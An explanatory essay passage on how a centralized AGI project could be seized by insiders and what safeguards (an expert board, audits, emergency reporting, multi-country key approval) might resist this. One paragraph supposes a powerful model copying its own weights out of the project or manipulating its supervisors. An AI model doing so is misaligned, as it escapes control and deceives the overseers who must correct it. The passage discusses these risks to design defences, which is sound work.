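An insider who took control of the platform wouldn't have to compete with it. The insider could be a president who ignored the agreed limits, a group of managers, or a member state that hosted most of the data centres. This danger grows with the platform's lead. Someone who seized one of five similar AI companies today would still face four others with nearly equal systems. More people would be willing to take the risk if the platform were far ahead of everyone else.

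AI could also make seizing control easier. Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who can refuse. If AI systems did most of the platform's research, security and administration, a small group that controlled their instructions would have fewer people to persuade.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a government-run project prepare for internal power grabs as well as stolen model weights and military threats. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to block major decisions, such as training a new model or giving an AI system more freedom. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate its risks, and staff who objected could stay anonymous by having a representative argue for them.

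The project would also need a fast way to report emergencies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies began using in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. A similar system would help if the managers didn't know about the danger, but not if they were causing it. A president determined to misuse the platform could also ignore the board, and the courts might take months to respond.

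The insider might even be the AI. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a powerful enough model could copy its own weights out of the project or manipulate the people supervising it. This could happen during training or internal use, before the platform released anything, so having no competitors would not prevent it.

Sharing control among several countries would give some protection. Suppose each of the nine founding members in Forethought's plan held one key, and the platform could run only while at least five of them approved. A group would then need five keys to seize it. Requiring seven approvals would make a seizure harder, but any three members could then shut the platform down by refusing. A hostile state could therefore stop it by bribing or threatening only three governments.
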